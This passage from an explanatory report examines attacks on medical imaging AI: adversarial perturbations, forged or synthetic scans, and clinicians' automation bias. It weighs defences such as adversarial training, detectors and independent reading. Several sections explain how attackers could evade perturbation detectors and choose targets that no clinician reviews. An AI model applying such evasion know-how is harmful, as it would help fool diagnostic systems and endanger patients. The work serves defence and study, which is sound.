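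Wang and colleagues warn that a claimant who has a normal X-ray could ask a general-purpose model to add disease to it. The result could be more convincing than an image generated whole because it keeps much of the claimant's own anatomy.

Scientific publishing is another possible target, because reviewers often see only the finished picture. *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, published in October 2026, reports that 24 researchers who review papers for journals did no better than chance when judging altered images. ChatGPT Images 2.0 had made these by reversing the results shown in real published figures, so none was wholly synthetic. The figures were western blots, in which dark bands show how much of a protein a sample contains, and photographs of tumours from mice, so the results don't apply directly to clinical scans. The mouse kidney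 study is closer to a test of wholly synthetic research images. In that study, 15 real pictures were enough to train a model whose images people found harder to classify than genuine ones.

In a hospital, a synthetic image also has to match the patient's notes and earlier scans, down to a healed rib or a pacemaker. *Natural Language Processing and Graph Theory* says that professional guidelines direct radiologists to compare new scans with old ones, and cites a finding that 5% of radiology errors came from failing to do so.

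Clinicians can fail to notice even that an image shows the wrong patient. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* reports at least 67 known cases among 1.7 million examinations at one large centre in which staff had mixed up patients. When a hospital began photographing patients alongside their portable X-rays, it found two such errors in roughly the first 8,000 examinations, about six times the earlier rate. Two cases are too few for a reliable estimate, but they suggest that many mix-ups go unnoticed. A radiologist who did notice that a synthetic chest X-ray didn't match the patient might assume that somebody had filed it under the wrong name and order another.

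That new X-ray would protect the patient, but it would not stop every kind of attack. Tordjman also warns that hackers could insert synthetic images into a hospital's records to undermine trust in the records. These images wouldn't need to match the patients, because discovering a few fakes would give doctors reason to doubt the hospital's other images.

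## Does clinician review of AI findings stop an attack?

Clinician review can stop an attack that leaves the patient's true condition visible in the image, but only if the clinician judges the image independently of the AI. Experiments with wrong AI advice suggest that many clinicians do not. In some uses of AI, nobody looks at the image.

### The argument for review

Because an adversarial perturbation leaves the disease visible, Zhou and colleagues expect radiologists to catch such attacks in the course of their daily reading.

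Two small tests give some evidence that clinician review can stop an attack. The pathologist who worked with Foote and colleagues read most of the altered images the same way as the originals. So did the clinician who judged the X-rays in *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, although that attack cut one model's AUC from 0.79 to 0.39.

However, neither test showed an AI answer to the people reading the images. In a hospital, the AI's answer is often available before the radiologist reads the image, as the designers of the Pennsylvania system intended. A radiologist who has already seen "no cancer" may search the image less carefully or dismiss a doubtful finding. The tendency to accept a machine's advice when other evidence contradicts it is called *automation bias*.

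Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, argue that an attack that fools only the model is "halfway successful", because it still has to change the final decision. Research on attacks has mostly ignored this second step. Fan and colleagues filtered a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples and found only nine that dealt seriously with the people who use the AI. Their filter relied on keywords and automatic text comparison, so it may have missed some, but such papers are clearly rare.

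### What wrong advice does to radiologists

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale whose higher categories mean a stronger suspicion of cancer. A supposed AI suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

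| Radiologists | Average experience | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 2.8 years | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 5.4 years | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 15.2 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The group sizes come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), and the years of experience come from AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023).

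Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong advice wrong. The result is less dramatic than it looks, partly because a wrong BI-RADS category may be only one step too high or too low, which is not always a wrong diagnosis. The experiment also compared wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of the drop in accuracy comes from losing the help that right advice gave.

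*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) found much the same with 92 radiologists, who rated each breast separately on 15 mammograms. The AI made 30 suggestions, one for each breast, and eight were wrong. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% of the time when it was wrong. They chose to see the suggestion, by clicking a button, in 84% of cases. More than half read fewer than ten mammograms a week, and specialists might have done better, although recent practice made no significant difference within the study.

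*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest measure of the harm, because its radiologists also read the same images without AI. Six radiologists read 90 chest X-rays in each of four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. In three sessions they received results from an invented AI, which called four cancers "normal" and eight healthy patients "abnormal". The analysis excludes one radiologist who suspected the experiment's real purpose.

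| Session | Cancers missed when the AI said "normal" | Healthy patients sent for CT when the AI said "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted afterwards | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with a box around suspicious areas | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Without AI, the radiologists correctly followed up the four cancers 97.3% of the time. With a false "normal" on file, they did so 67.0% of the time, so the advice overturned an estimated 31% of their correct decisions. For the healthy patients, correct decisions fell from 48.6% to 14.0%, a relative drop of about 71%.

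The false alarms were probably more persuasive because ordering another scan feels like the cautious choice. If that holds generally, reviewers will be less likely to challenge an attacker's changes when they add signs of disease, as in most insurance fraud, than when they hide a cancer. But the figure for missed cancers comes from only five people and four X-rays.

The problem is older than modern AI. Bernstein and colleagues cite an earlier mammography experiment with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious spots. When the software missed a cancer, readers using it reported the cancer 21% of the time, compared with 46% of the time for readers without it.

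### Studies that found a smaller effect

Some experiments with real AI systems found that wrong advice did less damage, at least among experts. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) tested nine radiologists on 20 scans of the brain's arteries, half of which contained a false alarm that a commercial product had actually produced. The radiologists looked at the AI's marks before the original images.

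Without AI, the three inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at 63.3% of the falsely marked places. With AI, this fell to 23.3%. Among the three moderately experienced readers, it fell from 60.0% to 46.7%, which could be due to chance. For the three very experienced readers, all certified neuroradiologists, it was 63.3% both with and without AI. This shows that the sharp drop in the Dratsch experiment is not inevitable, but groups of three readers are too small to prove that experts are immune.

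*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a larger test, a randomised trial in which pathologists made 5,264 diagnoses with AI assistance. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and in 93 of those the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong answer. In 81 of the 93, however, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI, so the AI's advice changed a right answer into a wrong one only 12 times.

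Pathologists had got at most 39 of the 120 cases (120 minus 81) right unaided, and the AI overturned 12 of those correct answers, or at least 31%. The small harm therefore doesn't show that the pathologists were hard to sway. It was small mainly because the AI was rarely wrong, and the slides it got wrong were usually hard for people too. An attacker can make the AI wrong more often, and on slides that people find easy.

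*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an automation bias rate of 7%. Pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, saw an AI estimate, and could then revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment about whether the percentage was above 25%. The 560 include the cases where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, so experts who started out right must have followed wrong advice more than 7% of the times they received it. Time pressure didn't make such reversals more common, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

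Other studies of ordinary AI errors fall between these results. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, readers accepted 70% of the AI's missed abnormalities and about three-quarters of its false alarms. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers of mammograms corrected 63% of the AI's false alarms for large, harmless calcium deposits, 46% for small ones and 21% for benign masses. Reviewers apparently correct the AI much more often when the harmless explanation is obvious.

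The rate of automation bias depends on how a study defines it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, which tested trainee doctors on breast imaging, counts any answer that matches the AI's wrong suggestion as automation bias. By that definition, the lung pathology trial would have a rate of 77.5%, although most of those pathologists had reached the wrong diagnosis on their own.

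### Planted errors and real attacks

In all these experiments, either the researchers invented the wrong advice or the AI made an ordinary mistake. No published study seems to have tested clinicians with AI advice corrupted by an actual perturbation. How well the results apply to an attack therefore depends on how the errors it causes would differ from the ones tested.

An attack could produce errors that are easier to catch than a model's ordinary mistakes. Models seldom miss a large, obvious tumour, but a perturbation can make them miss one, and a radiologist would presumably notice. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues made six of their eight wrong suggestions off by only one BI-RADS category, because they feared that larger errors would destroy trust in the system. Yet the radiologists' own errors were largest on the two breasts where the suggestion was off by two categories, so they did not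 automatically notice a larger error.

An attack could also produce errors that are harder to catch. An attacker who knows that reviewers defer to the AI on difficult images can alter only those. The model may also give its wrong answer with high confidence, as the attacked models did in the 2018 experiment by Finlayson and colleagues.

### Multiplying the chances

If a perturbation leaves the image readable, two things have to happen before it causes a wrong diagnosis. It has to flip the AI's answer, and the reviewer has to follow that answer:

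P(error gets through) = P(AI flipped) × P(reviewer follows, given that the AI is flipped)

The Dratsch experiment gives a rough value for the second factor. When given wrong advice, inexperienced radiologists misrated 80.2% of the mammograms, moderately experienced ones 75.2%, and very experienced ones 54.5%. For the first factor, an attacker with full access to the model might succeed every time. An attacker without access might succeed about 60% of the time, which is close to the 2018 result on skin photographs.

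| Reviewer | AI flipped 100% of the time | AI flipped 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 48% |
| Moderately experienced | 75% | 45% |
| Very experienced | 55% | 33% |

On these figures, an expert reviewer would stop about half of the flipped answers and a beginner about a fifth. The table probably makes review look worse than it is, because some wrong ratings were not due to the advice. Inexperienced radiologists got 20.3% wrong even with right advice. If each group would have made the same share of errors with no advice as with right advice, wrong advice overturned about 75% of the inexperienced radiologists' correct ratings and 45% of the experts'. Both groups would probably have done somewhat worse with no advice, which would make the true shares lower still. Using the 31% from Bernstein's missed cancers, a perturbation that flipped the AI 60% of the time would get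 past both the AI and the reviewer only about 19% of the time.

The formula multiplies two averages, so it underestimates an attack's success rate when the images that fool the AI are also more likely to mislead the reviewer. Suppose that half of a clinic's images are clear and half are borderline. A perturbation flips the AI's answer on 30% of the clear images and 90% of the borderline ones, and the reviewer follows a wrong answer 10% of the time on clear images and 80% of the time on borderline ones. The average flip rate is 60% and the average follow rate is 45%, which multiply to 27%. But the attack succeeds on 3% of clear images and 72% of borderline ones, or 37.5% overall, and an attacker who perturbs only borderline images gets the higher rate.

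Content manipulation doesn't fit the formula at all, because it can deceive the reviewer directly. The outcome depends on both the type of alteration and the way the clinic uses its AI:

| | Faint noise | Content manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician reads independently | The image is truthful, so the attack adds no error to the clinician's reading | The clinician sees the forgery; unwarned radiologists accepted nearly all of CT-GAN's added cancers and missed the great majority of the removed ones |
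| Clinician sees the AI answer first | Error if the AI is flipped and the clinician follows it | The AI usually agrees with the forgery and so seems to confirm it |
| AI score decides who reads the image | A lowered score reduces or delays human reading; a raised score increases it | A removed tumour gets less reading; an added one gets more, from readers who may well accept it |
| No clinician | Every flipped answer stands | Every forgery that fools the AI stands, 69% in Zhou's test |

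Independent reading therefore defends well against noise but poorly against a good forgery. Clinicians' ability to spot an alteration matters for forgeries (second column) but hardly at all for noise (first column), where they only need to read the image correctly.

### Why sensible trust fails against an attacker

Deferring to an AI can be sensible rather than lazy. Suppose an AI is right about 95% of scans and a radiologist about 85%, and their mistakes are independent. They disagree on 18.5% of scans, and the AI is right in 77% of those disagreements, so a radiologist who always deferred to it would become more accurate.

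Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues similarly found that their invented AI was right more often than the radiologists (73% against 64%), and that radiologists who disagreed with it were wrong 70% of the time. Radiologists who learn from such experience will come to defer to the AI.

Now suppose that an attacker perturbs one scan in 1,000, and that the AI is right about only 40% of those. Its overall accuracy drops from 95% to 94.9%, which nobody would notice. But when the radiologist and the AI disagree about an attacked scan, the radiologist is right 89% of the time. Deferring to the AI works on ordinary scans but is usually a mistake in these disagreements, and the radiologist has no way of knowing which scans were attacked. The AI's past accuracy is a poor guide to how it will do on an image that somebody chose because the AI would get it wrong.

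Fan and colleagues point out that an attacker also depends on users' trust, because users who see a few conspicuous errors soon stop relying on a system and can't then be misled by it. This would restrain someone who wanted to disrupt a whole hospital, but it would do little against a fraudster or someone who wants to harm one patient, who needs only a few wrong answers from an otherwise reliable system. Fan and colleagues add that users check less carefully when a model starts out accurate, as Dratsch's radiologists may have done after ten correct suggestions.

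Disagreement with the AI is much better evidence that the AI is wrong when several radiologists share it. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* reports 86 cases where at least five radiologists contradicted the AI, and the radiologists were right in 76 of them. A hospital can't have five people read every X-ray, but it could have a second radiologist give an opinion whenever the first disagrees with the AI.

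The colleague would have to read the image without seeing the AI's answer. In the fracture study, AI assistance raised a measure of agreement between radiologists from 0.52 to 0.74, and in the fetal ultrasound study agreement rose from 26% to 72%. Much of this increase is good, since readers who are right more often also agree more often. But two readers who have seen the same wrong answer may also agree on it, and the second reading then adds less protection than it seems to.

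### When a low score means less attention

Some clinics use AI to decide how much human attention an image gets. The largest test of this is MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden. In standard screening there, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest.

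The results were good for patients. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the AI group had 6.4 cancers detected per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Cancers found between screening rounds, a sign of what screening had missed, were no more common with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000).

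MASAI shows that the scores were reliable enough to distribute radiologists' time when nobody was tampering with the images, but it did not test what happens when somebody is. A perturbation that lowers a cancer's score from 10 to 5 means that one radiologist reads the images instead of two. If each radiologist would independently miss 20% of such cancers, losing the second reader would raise the chance of a miss from 4% to 20%. If the low score also made the remaining radiologist miss 31% of the cancers they would otherwise have found, as the false "normal" did in Bernstein's experiment, the chance would rise to about 45%. These numbers are only an illustration, but in a system of this type a single false score can both remove one reader and mislead the other.

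Autonomous systems report results without a clinician reading the images. Sánchez describes a trial of autonomous screening for diabetic eye disease in 900 people, in which the AI detected the disease in 87.2% of patients who had it and correctly cleared 90.7% of healthy patients, with no specialist checking its answers at the point of care. In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained European certification for ChestLink, software that reports normal chest X-rays by itself.

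When clinicians see only the patients an AI flags as abnormal, their review can catch false positives but not false negatives. If an attack makes the AI report eye disease in a healthy patient, an ophthalmologist examines the eye and finds nothing wrong. If it makes the AI report a diseased eye as healthy, the patient goes home, and perhaps nobody looks again until the next screening. The same is true of chest X-rays when radiologists read only the ones the AI flags.

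An attacker's best target is whichever AI finding no clinician checks. In screening, that finding is "normal". It is "disease present" for an insurer that approves claims automatically and has clinicians review only refusals, as Medicare's WISeR programme may. A designer who asks only whether there is "a human in the loop" can easily miss this, because a clinician may review thousands of cases a week without seeing the kind an attacker would produce.

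Triage that changes only the order of reading is safer because a radiologist still sees every scan. A falsely low score then delays the reading but doesn't prevent it. The delay can still be dangerous, since a patient with a collapsed lung may not be able to wait until the end of the list.

AuntMinnie reports that the radiologist Pascal Baltzer, in an editorial on the Dratsch experiment, suggested running AI in the background as a triage system to reduce automation bias. If radiologists never see the AI's opinion, it can't sway their reading. But this protection depends on their reading every image with normal care. If the hidden score also decides which images they skip, an attacker can keep an altered image from being reviewed by fooling the AI alone.

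### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is for clinicians to record their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite older studies in which CAD marks did more harm when readers saw them while reading the image than when they saw them afterwards. Recording a diagnosis first also makes any disagreement with the AI visible, and a strange disagreement about a clear image is one of the few signs of a perturbation that a clinician could notice.

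Having clinicians judge an image before they see the AI's output does not remove the influence of wrong advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) had 94 radiographers and students judge X-rays of the arm and hand before showing them the output of a weak AI, which was right on only 12 of 21 examinations. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* also gave their own estimates first, and some still abandoned correct ones. Hospitals would need a rule for handling disagreements between clinician and AI, such as asking a colleague who hasn't seen the AI's answer.

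The main drawback is the extra time. In the aneurysm study, readings averaged 179.4 seconds without AI and 136.0 seconds with the AI's marks shown first. Losing that saving would add about 72 minutes per 100 scans, plus the time needed to look at the AI result afterwards. In breast screening, returning to two independent readings for everyone would give up MASAI's 44% reduction in reading workload. Where radiologists are scarce, that could mean longer waits for every patient to protect against an attack that may never happen.

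Patients could still benefit from the AI if readers examined each scan before seeing its marks, because the readers could then add any aneurysms they had overlooked. In the aneurysm study, inexperienced readers found only 69% of real aneurysms without AI and all of them with it.

Independent reading also requires clinicians who can still read images well without AI. Sánchez cites a colonoscopy study in which doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before AI became routine and in 22.4% afterwards. A single before-and-after comparison can't prove that AI eroded their skill. If AI did erode it, independent reading would become a weaker defence the longer a hospital used AI.

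Explaining the AI's findings to clinicians has had mixed results. In Bernstein's experiment, missed cancers fell from 33.0% to 20.7% when the AI drew boxes around suspicious areas, although it drew none around the cancers it had missed. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that the boxes saved effort on other images, leaving more for these cancers. But the session with boxes always came last, so practice may have helped too. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave some radiologists a heatmap of the areas behind the AI's suggestion, and others a heatmap with numerical details. Neither group made significantly fewer errors than radiologists who saw the suggestion alone.

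Warnings about AI did no better. In the same study, a video about its limits made no significant difference, and Sánchez describes a trial in which wrong advice still misled doctors trained in AI. A clinician who is sceptical of AI in general still has no way to tell which answers to doubt.

Dratsch has proposed showing how confident the AI is in each answer. This could help with ordinary mistakes if the model tends to be less confident in them. It might backfire when an image has been perturbed, because the attacker can also make the model confident in the wrong answer. A reviewer would then see a false result marked as nearly certain.

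A related approach, *selective prediction*, hides the AI's answer when it is likely to be wrong and leaves the decision to the clinician. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 259 clinicians, who chose treatments for hospital patients with severe breathing problems after seeing their notes, test results and chest X-rays. On the decisions where the AI tended to be wrong, the clinicians chose correctly 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its answers. Hiding the wrong answers recovered part of the loss, but clinicians who read that the AI was deferring to them left sick patients untreated more often. They may have taken the missing answer as a sign that nothing was wrong.

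Even that partial success depended on knowing the patients' diagnoses, which Jabbour and colleagues used to withhold every wrong answer. A system in clinical use would have to estimate which answers were wrong, and if it relied on the model's confidence, it would let through a false answer given with high confidence.

Hospitals could also make it easier for clinicians to disagree with the AI. Bernstein's radiologists sent slightly fewer healthy patients for CT when they believed nobody would keep the AI's result (80.5% against 86.0%). Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up an AI finding even if they doubted it. Their fear may be justified, as *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with AI are more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Dratsch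 also recommends that users feel accountable for their own decisions, but if that means being sued for disagreeing with the AI, it may push them to accept its findings.

A hospital could address this problem by keeping the AI result together with the clinician's earlier, independent diagnosis and a short reason for any disagreement. That would help a doctor who rejected a false result defend the decision later. Deleting AI results would be a bad solution, because an investigator who suspected an attack would need them.

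If having radiologists independently read every image is too expensive, a clinic can have them read a random sample of the images that the AI has cleared. If they read 5% of them, one patient's altered image has a 95% chance of being left out of the sample. If someone alters 50 images, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Sampling is therefore useful against fraud or sabotage that affects many images, but it gives almost no protection to a single targeted patient.

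## What protects against altered images besides the clinician's eye?

Most technical defences work against one kind of alteration and do little against the others. The broadest defence is proof that a file has not changed since the scanner made it, but hospitals seem to use it rarely, and it can't expose a dishonest scanner operator. Clinicians can't fill these gaps alone. Training them to spot fakes has helped only a little, and having them read an image before seeing the AI's answer helps only if the image still shows the patient's true condition.

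### Training a model on attacks

In *adversarial training*, a developer attacks a model while it is still learning and teaches it the right answer for the attacked images. Madry and colleagues gave the method its standard form in 2017:

min over θ of the average, over all training images x, of [ max over x′ of L(f(x′), y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's settings, y is the correct answer for image x, and every pixel of x′ must stay within ε of its value in x. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbed image that makes the model's error L as large as possible, which PGD solves approximately. The outer part is ordinary training, but on these worst cases instead of the original images. If each attack takes 20 steps, every training image needs about 20 extra gradient calculations, so training can take about twenty times as much computation.

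A linear model shows why adversarial training can also reduce accuracy. An attacker can shift a linear score by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. For the 50,176-pixel image attacked with an ε of 0.02, that is about 10, enough to lower a sick patient's score from 5 to −5. Adversarial training therefore favours smaller weights. Suppose it reduces the maximum shift to 2 and the patient's unaltered score to 4. An attacker can then lower the score only to 2, which is still an 88% probability of disease, so the attack fails. But the model became steadier by ignoring faint clues spread over many pixels, some of which were real signs of disease. Another patient, whose cancer showed only in such clues, may now score below the threshold without any attack.

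Joel and colleagues tested adversarial training on their three cancer models. They trained on equal numbers of normal and attacked images, and made the attacked ones with the basic iterative method (BIM), which resembles PGD without the random start. They compared adversarial training, a detector that removes suspicious images before classification, and the two together. The table gives the share of images that each version classified correctly.

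| Images | No defence | Adversarial training | Detector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT | 50.6% | 75.8% | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Mammograms | 50.2% | 66.6% | 76.4% | 70.4% |
| Brain MRI | 50.0% | 87.9% | 74.1% | 80.0% |

The undefended models all scored about 50% on the mixture of normal and attacked images because the attack reversed nearly every answer, so their errors on attacked images offset their correct answers on normal ones. The retrained CT model did as well on the mixture as the original had on normal images alone (75.4%), so retraining does not seem to have reduced its accuracy. The retrained mammography model scored about ten percentage points below its original 76.4%. The figures do not separate normal from attacked images, so it is unclear how much of that loss would affect patients whose images have not been altered.

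The comparison between the detector and the retrained model is uneven because Joel and colleagues did not count attacked images that the detector removed, whereas the retrained model had to classify every attacked image. With a perfect detector, the original model would therefore score exactly what it scores on normal images, which is roughly what happened on CT and mammograms. Patients whose images were removed would still need a diagnosis.

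The results may also overstate how well adversarial training works. The team seems to have computed the attacked images only on the original model and then tested the retrained model on the same images. An attacker with a copy of the retrained model would compute new perturbations for it.

Some researchers are more pessimistic about using the method in medicine. In a 2024 review, *Securing the Diagnosis of Medical Imaging*, Al Nasim, Biswas and colleagues warn that adding many attacked images to the training set can seriously reduce accuracy. Joel and colleagues also describe a trade-off with accuracy on unaltered images, though their own CT result suggests that the loss is not inevitable.

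Even when adversarial training works, it protects only against the kinds of changes that the developer included. A model trained on changes of up to 0.004 per pixel may still fail when they reach 0.02. An adversarial patch changes a few pixels by far more than the training limit, and a rotation moves all of them. Adversarial training does nothing against a painted tumour or a synthetic X-ray, because a robust model should report disease when the image shows disease.

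### Detecting a perturbation

A developer can instead leave the diagnostic model unchanged and add software that checks each image for signs of an attack. If the software flags an image, the hospital can hide the AI's answer and have a radiologist read the image without it.

In early tests, software detected altered medical images very accurately. Ma and colleagues took the features that a diagnostic network computes just before its final answer and trained a second, simpler classifier on them to separate normal images from attacked ones. This classifier had an AUC above 98% on retinal photographs, chest X-rays and skin photographs, against all four attacks they tried. Another detector measured how closely an image's features resembled those of training images with the same diagnosis, and its AUC was above 99% in every test. On everyday photographs, such detectors often had an AUC below 80%.

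The reason seems to be that attacks distort a medical network's features more than they need to. Ma and colleagues found that perturbations shifted the network's attention from the lesion to areas unrelated to the diagnosis. *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023) explains the distortion mathematically for models with two possible answers. Each step of an ordinary attack pushes the final features in the same direction, because the weights that connect them to the answer don't change. The features end up where those of real images almost never lie.

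Ma and colleagues' tests had some weaknesses. The skin test set contained at most 107 photographs. They also reported that a detector trained on one attack recognised the other three perfectly, but they trained and tested it on attacked versions of the same patients' images. The result shows that the attacks leave similar traces, but it is poor evidence of how well the detector would work on new patients' images.

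Joel and colleagues compared five detectors on new images and found larger differences. Against PGD with a limit of 0.004, the best detector, a ResNet, correctly classified 100% of the CT images and mammograms and 90.0% of the MRI scans as normal or attacked. A random forest, a simpler method, was correct on only 67.1% of mammograms, where guessing would give 50%. All five detectors were less accurate against very small perturbations.

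Joel and colleagues find this tolerable because very small perturbations also do less damage. But the damage depends on the diagnostic model. Ma and colleagues' chest X-ray classifier failed under changes too small for an ordinary 8-bit file to store.

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a way to detect altered images without a second model. The method adds a little random noise to an image and measures how much the diagnostic AI's score changes. The noise hardly affects the score of a normal image, but it disrupts a computed perturbation, whose effect depends on the combined changes to many pixels. For example, a healthy scan's score might move from 0.10 to 0.12, while a perturbed scan's score drops from 0.60 to 0.20, close to its value before the perturbation. The software raises an alarm if the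 change is more than twice the standard deviation of the changes in normal images. The researchers repeated the noise test eight times and took the median, so that one unusual noise pattern would not decide the result.

Tests of this method covered chest X-rays, brain MRI and retinal photographs, with two convolutional networks and a vision transformer. On average, it caught 94.8% of successful attacks and raised false alarms on 3.0% of normal images. Detection ranged from 81.7% to 99.8%, depending on the images, model and attack. A hospital that processed 100,000 normal images a year would get about 3,000 false alarms, which is manageable if each one only means that a radiologist reads the image without AI. False alarms would be a much bigger burden for an autonomous system with no radiologist available.

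Detection was easier in this experiment because the researchers stopped each repeated attack as soon as the model's answer changed. Many of the attacked images were therefore probably only just past the decision threshold, where noise can easily change the answer back. Noise might not do so if the attack had continued until the model was highly confident in the wrong answer, as the models were in the 2018 experiment. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska concede that their method would be weaker against patches, which a person would have to catch instead.

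### Why a detector needs an informed opponent

All these detection rates come from attacks designed to fool only the diagnostic model. An attacker who knows that a detector exists will look for an image that fools the model and also gets past the detector. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how well detection would work against such an attacker.

When Yao and colleagues designed attacks to keep the features looking normal, the AUCs of most detectors fell from near 100% to below 80%, although no pixel changed by more than one grey level. Keeping the detector's design secret would not have helped much, because the attack didn't require knowing which detector was in use.

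Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska argue that nobody can design an attack to evade their method, since it would have to work despite random noise. They did not test this. The adversarial patches of 2018 give reason to doubt it, because their makers optimised them to work at random positions, sizes and angles. An attack that can allow for random placement may also be able to allow for random noise, though the change to the image would probably have to be larger and more visible.

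A detector can still be useful even if a determined expert could evade it. It makes the attack harder, and in insurance fraud the effort required decides whether perturbing an image is worthwhile. It would also catch people who use a ready-made tool without understanding it. But a hospital that reads "98%" in a product brochure should ask whether the developer tested the detector against attackers who knew about it.

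### Detecting a painted tumour or a synthetic scan

Software that looks for perturbations isn't designed to detect a convincing false tumour. To find these, researchers have built detectors that search for traces left by the editing program or image generator. Detectors made for ordinary photographs often work poorly on CT scans, because a camera leaves fairly uniform noise across a picture, whereas a CT scanner reconstructs each slice from many X-ray measurements and leaves uneven noise.

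*Back-in-Time Diffusion* (2024), from Mirsky's group, detects forgeries with a diffusion model trained only on real scans, so training requires no forged examples. The model runs a single step of noise removal on a suspicious patch of a scan. This step barely changes real tissue but tends to remove the fine patterns left by another generator. The score is the average squared difference between the patch before and after this step, and a high score suggests a forgery.

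The method had an average AUC of 0.90 for added tumours, compared with 0.79 for the best rival. For removed tumours the paper reports 0.96, but that average seems to leave out the hardest case, CT scans from which CT-GAN had removed a nodule. On those scans the AUC was only 0.55, and no rival did better than 0.60. Including this case lowers the average for removals to about 0.82. The team thinks the method did poorly here because CT-GAN adds noise that hides its changes. Unwarned radiologists had also missed the great majority of tumours removed in this way, so the software is least reliable on a kind of tampering that clinicians also struggle to detect.

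The detector was also given a small patch around the altered spot, so the test only applies when somebody already knows where to look. A hospital could look for added nodules by checking every visible one, but to look for removed nodules it would have to check the whole lung. Checking thousands of patches per scan would produce many more false alarms.

Other detectors learn from labelled forgeries. In *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection*, Li, Xing and colleagues (2025) collected 116,000 images from six kinds of imaging, including pathology slides. Half were synthetic, made by 12 generators. Their detector examines the picture and its fine noise, then compares each new image with a small bank of known real and synthetic examples. It was right 91.6% of the time, while seven existing detectors, retrained on the same images, averaged between 60% and 72%. It also did better than a radiologist (72.3%),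 a pathologist (74.1%) and a gastroenterologist (68.5%) on images from their own fields. All the images were only 256 pixels wide, which may have hidden some faults that specialists would otherwise notice.

Chen and colleagues trained a detector on the edited X-rays, brain scans and retinal photographs in their MedForge collection. It marks a suspicious region, writes an explanation, and then gives a verdict. The explanation makes the result easier for a clinician to check but doesn't make it more accurate. A plain yes-or-no version was right 99.4% of the time, against 99.2% for the full one. The marked regions were also rough. On average, their overlap with the truly altered areas was only 31% of the total area the two covered together.

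For MRI, Raciti, Guarnera and colleagues (2026) analyse the frequencies in a scan in *The K-Space Signature*. Any scan can be described as a sum of waves, from broad ones that form the outline of the head to fine ones that carry texture and noise. The team calculates the average strength of each wave across many real brain scans and subtracts it from the scan being checked. The remainder depends less on the patient's anatomy and more on the machine that made the scan. Two scanner models from the same manufacturer, GE, left nearly identical patterns, while image generators left patterns of their own.

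These detectors all do worse when something about the images is new.

| Detector | What it detects | Familiar conditions | New conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Synthetic images of six kinds | 91.6% correct | 86.6%, on retinal images from a new generator |
| Chen and colleagues | Edited images | 99.2% correct | 93.9%, with four of the ten editors left out of training |
| Raciti and colleagues | Synthetic MRI scans | Over 99% correct | Up to 93%, with real scans from new scanner models |

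The second row understates how often the detector misses forgeries from new editors, because the test also included the six familiar ones. The detector caught about 94.5% of all the forgeries. If it still caught 99.2% of those from the familiar editors, it caught only about 87% of those from the four new ones. Its accuracy on genuine images also fell, from 99.2% to 92.9%, so it would wrongly flag about 7,000 of every 100,000 genuine images. Rival detectors did worse in this test, averaging 75% to 86%.

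The third row shows a different risk, that a hospital with a new scanner might suddenly get false alarms on its own patients' scans. The method would probably also struggle to detect a small painted-in tumour, because it relies on patterns spread over the entire scan and the tumour leaves nearly all of the scanner's pattern in place.

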